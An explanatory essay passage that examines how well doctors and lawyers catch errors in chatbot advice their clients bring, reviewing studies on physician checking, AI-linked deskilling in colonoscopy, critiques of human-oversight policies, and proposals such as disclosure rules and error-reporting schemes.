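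Doctors who consult chatbots see themselves as a check on the chatbots' output. In *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge* (Kerman, Siden and colleagues, 2026), 22 American physicians worked through three invented cases with ChatGPT-4 and then gave interviews. They said they checked its output against their own knowledge and experience, and trusted it less when it gave no references. The argument that human experts are a backstop for AI requires this attitude. But such checking works worst where the doctor knows least, and the interviews recorded how doctors saw their role, not how many errors they caught.

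The filter would also weaken if using AI eroded the experts' knowledge. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) provides the best-known evidence of this. It covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 examinations they did without AI.

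The drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 10.5. Loss of skill is only one explanation. The researchers compared two periods and did not randomly assign patients to be examined without AI, so the later patients may have had fewer growths to find. The centres were also much busier in the later period, with 1,382 examinations including those with AI, and doctors find fewer growths when they are hurried.

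The doctors' results with the AI switched on are another reason for caution. They found an adenoma in 25.3% of those 734 examinations, slightly less often than before they had AI. Such systems usually raise detection, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients may have affected both groups. Three months is also a short time for doctors who have done thousands of examinations to lose a skill.

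Even if the effect is real, it was observed in doctors who had AI monitoring the screen as they worked. GPs whose patients bring in chatbot answers still have to take histories and examine people. They would run a similar risk only if they came to depend on patients' theories, or on a chatbot they used themselves, to suggest what might be wrong. A study of that risk would need to follow the same doctors for years and test them regularly without AI.

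### Critics of human oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 such policies. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, and that the policies nevertheless make faulty systems seem acceptable and shift responsibility from those who build or buy the systems to the person overseeing them. He would require agencies to show, before adopting a system, that it is suitable and that any human oversight works.

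His argument was about systems that agencies had chosen, such as tools that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. In some ways, it applies even better to a client's chatbot. An agency could at least train its staff and measure how often they caught errors, but no one is responsible for doing that for all the doctors and lawyers who might meet a ChatGPT user.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, its human operator may take the blame, even if they had little control. The operator then protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, after the autopilot disconnected and left the crew with a situation they did not understand.

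A doctor who misses a chatbot's error could end up in this position. The patient can sue the doctor for negligence, while the chatbot's maker can point to terms that told the patient to see a professional. But the idea does not excuse every expert. Abid Hussain, the solicitor in *Al-Haroun*, had far more control than the pilots did, because he could easily have checked the citations.

The obvious reply to these critics is that an imperfect check can still be worth having. Suppose that 1,000 people take a wrong belief from an AI assistant, 58% of them see a professional, as in KFF's poll, and those professionals correct 55% of the errors, the invented catch rate from the worked example. The professionals would then correct 319 people who would otherwise have kept the wrong belief.

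In the same calculation, experts who catch more than half of the errors they meet still remove less than a third of the total, leaving 681 people misinformed. If developers tested their assistants less carefully because they expected professionals to catch the mistakes, and wrong answers became 47% more common as a result, the increase would cancel out the experts' corrections. There is no direct evidence that developers do this, but the possibility is a reason for them to count errors before any expert has seen them, and not to treat the advice to see a doctor as a correction.

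Experts can also benefit when clients consult AI. The Chinese actors who knew when antibiotics were appropriate received fewer unnecessary prescriptions, and one of the Korean psychiatrists' patients came for treatment because an AI had advised it. An assistant that sends people to a professional sooner, with a clearer account of their symptoms, makes the professional more likely to be right. These benefits are a good reason to use assistants, but they don't make experts better at noticing when an assistant is wrong.

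### What could make the check stronger

The most common proposal is for experts to form their own view before hearing the AI's. In the trials described earlier, the order made little difference to overall accuracy, and committing first may reduce accuracy when the AI is right. Nobody has tested this approach with a client in the room. The evidence is too weak to support a general rule, but a doctor can ask about a patient's symptoms before asking for their theory without taking extra time. Similarly, a lawyer can read the client's documents before the client's research.

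Experts could also routinely ask every client about their use of AI. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Pro Se Advocacy in the AI Era*, several American judges have already ordered people without lawyers to disclose their use of AI and to certify that their citations are accurate. Certification should be more useful than disclosure, because an honest litigant has to look up each case before signing, while disclosure only warns the judge to be careful.

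There is less evidence that asking patients about chatbot use helps doctors. Patients are more forthcoming when a doctor raises the subject, but no study has shown that doctors who ask then catch more errors. Asking at the start could even do harm, because it invites the patient to begin with the chatbot's diagnosis. A clinic could test whether asking helps by putting the question on a random half of its intake forms and having other doctors review the diagnoses.

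Asking is of little use if doctors don't have time to deal with the answer. Two extra minutes with each of eight patients would take 16 minutes, nearly as long as two visits at the Sichuan hospital. The evidence for giving doctors that time is indirect. In the Dutch experiments, wrong suggestions clearly reduced accuracy only when participants had to hurry, but the experiments also differed in other ways. Whoever pays for the visit would also have to pay for the extra minutes, or doctors would still have the same reason to agree and move on.

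Developers could help experts catch errors by having the assistant write a note for the expert that sets out its reasoning and doubts. The results so far suggest caution about both. Explanations made laypeople in the skin trial follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, and chatbots that underrated psychiatric emergencies expressed high confidence every time. A more useful note might list the symptoms the client reported, state who first suggested the diagnosis, and name the examination or document that could prove it wrong. The note could also include whatever the patient's version omitted, since models already give clinicians information they leave out for patients. No one appears to have tested such a note, and it would be written by the same model that made the error.

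Finally, experts could report the errors they find. Anthropic invites users to flag a wrong answer with a button or by email, but the button is in the client's conversation, which the expert usually can't access. The schemes through which doctors report suspected side effects of drugs are a better model. A similar form for chatbots would need the name of the model, the date and, with the client's permission, the conversation. Like the court records of fake citations, the reports would not show how often assistants are wrong, but a developer could learn from them that its assistant keeps making the same mistake about, say, asthma attacks. One fix to the model would then also help clients who never see an expert.
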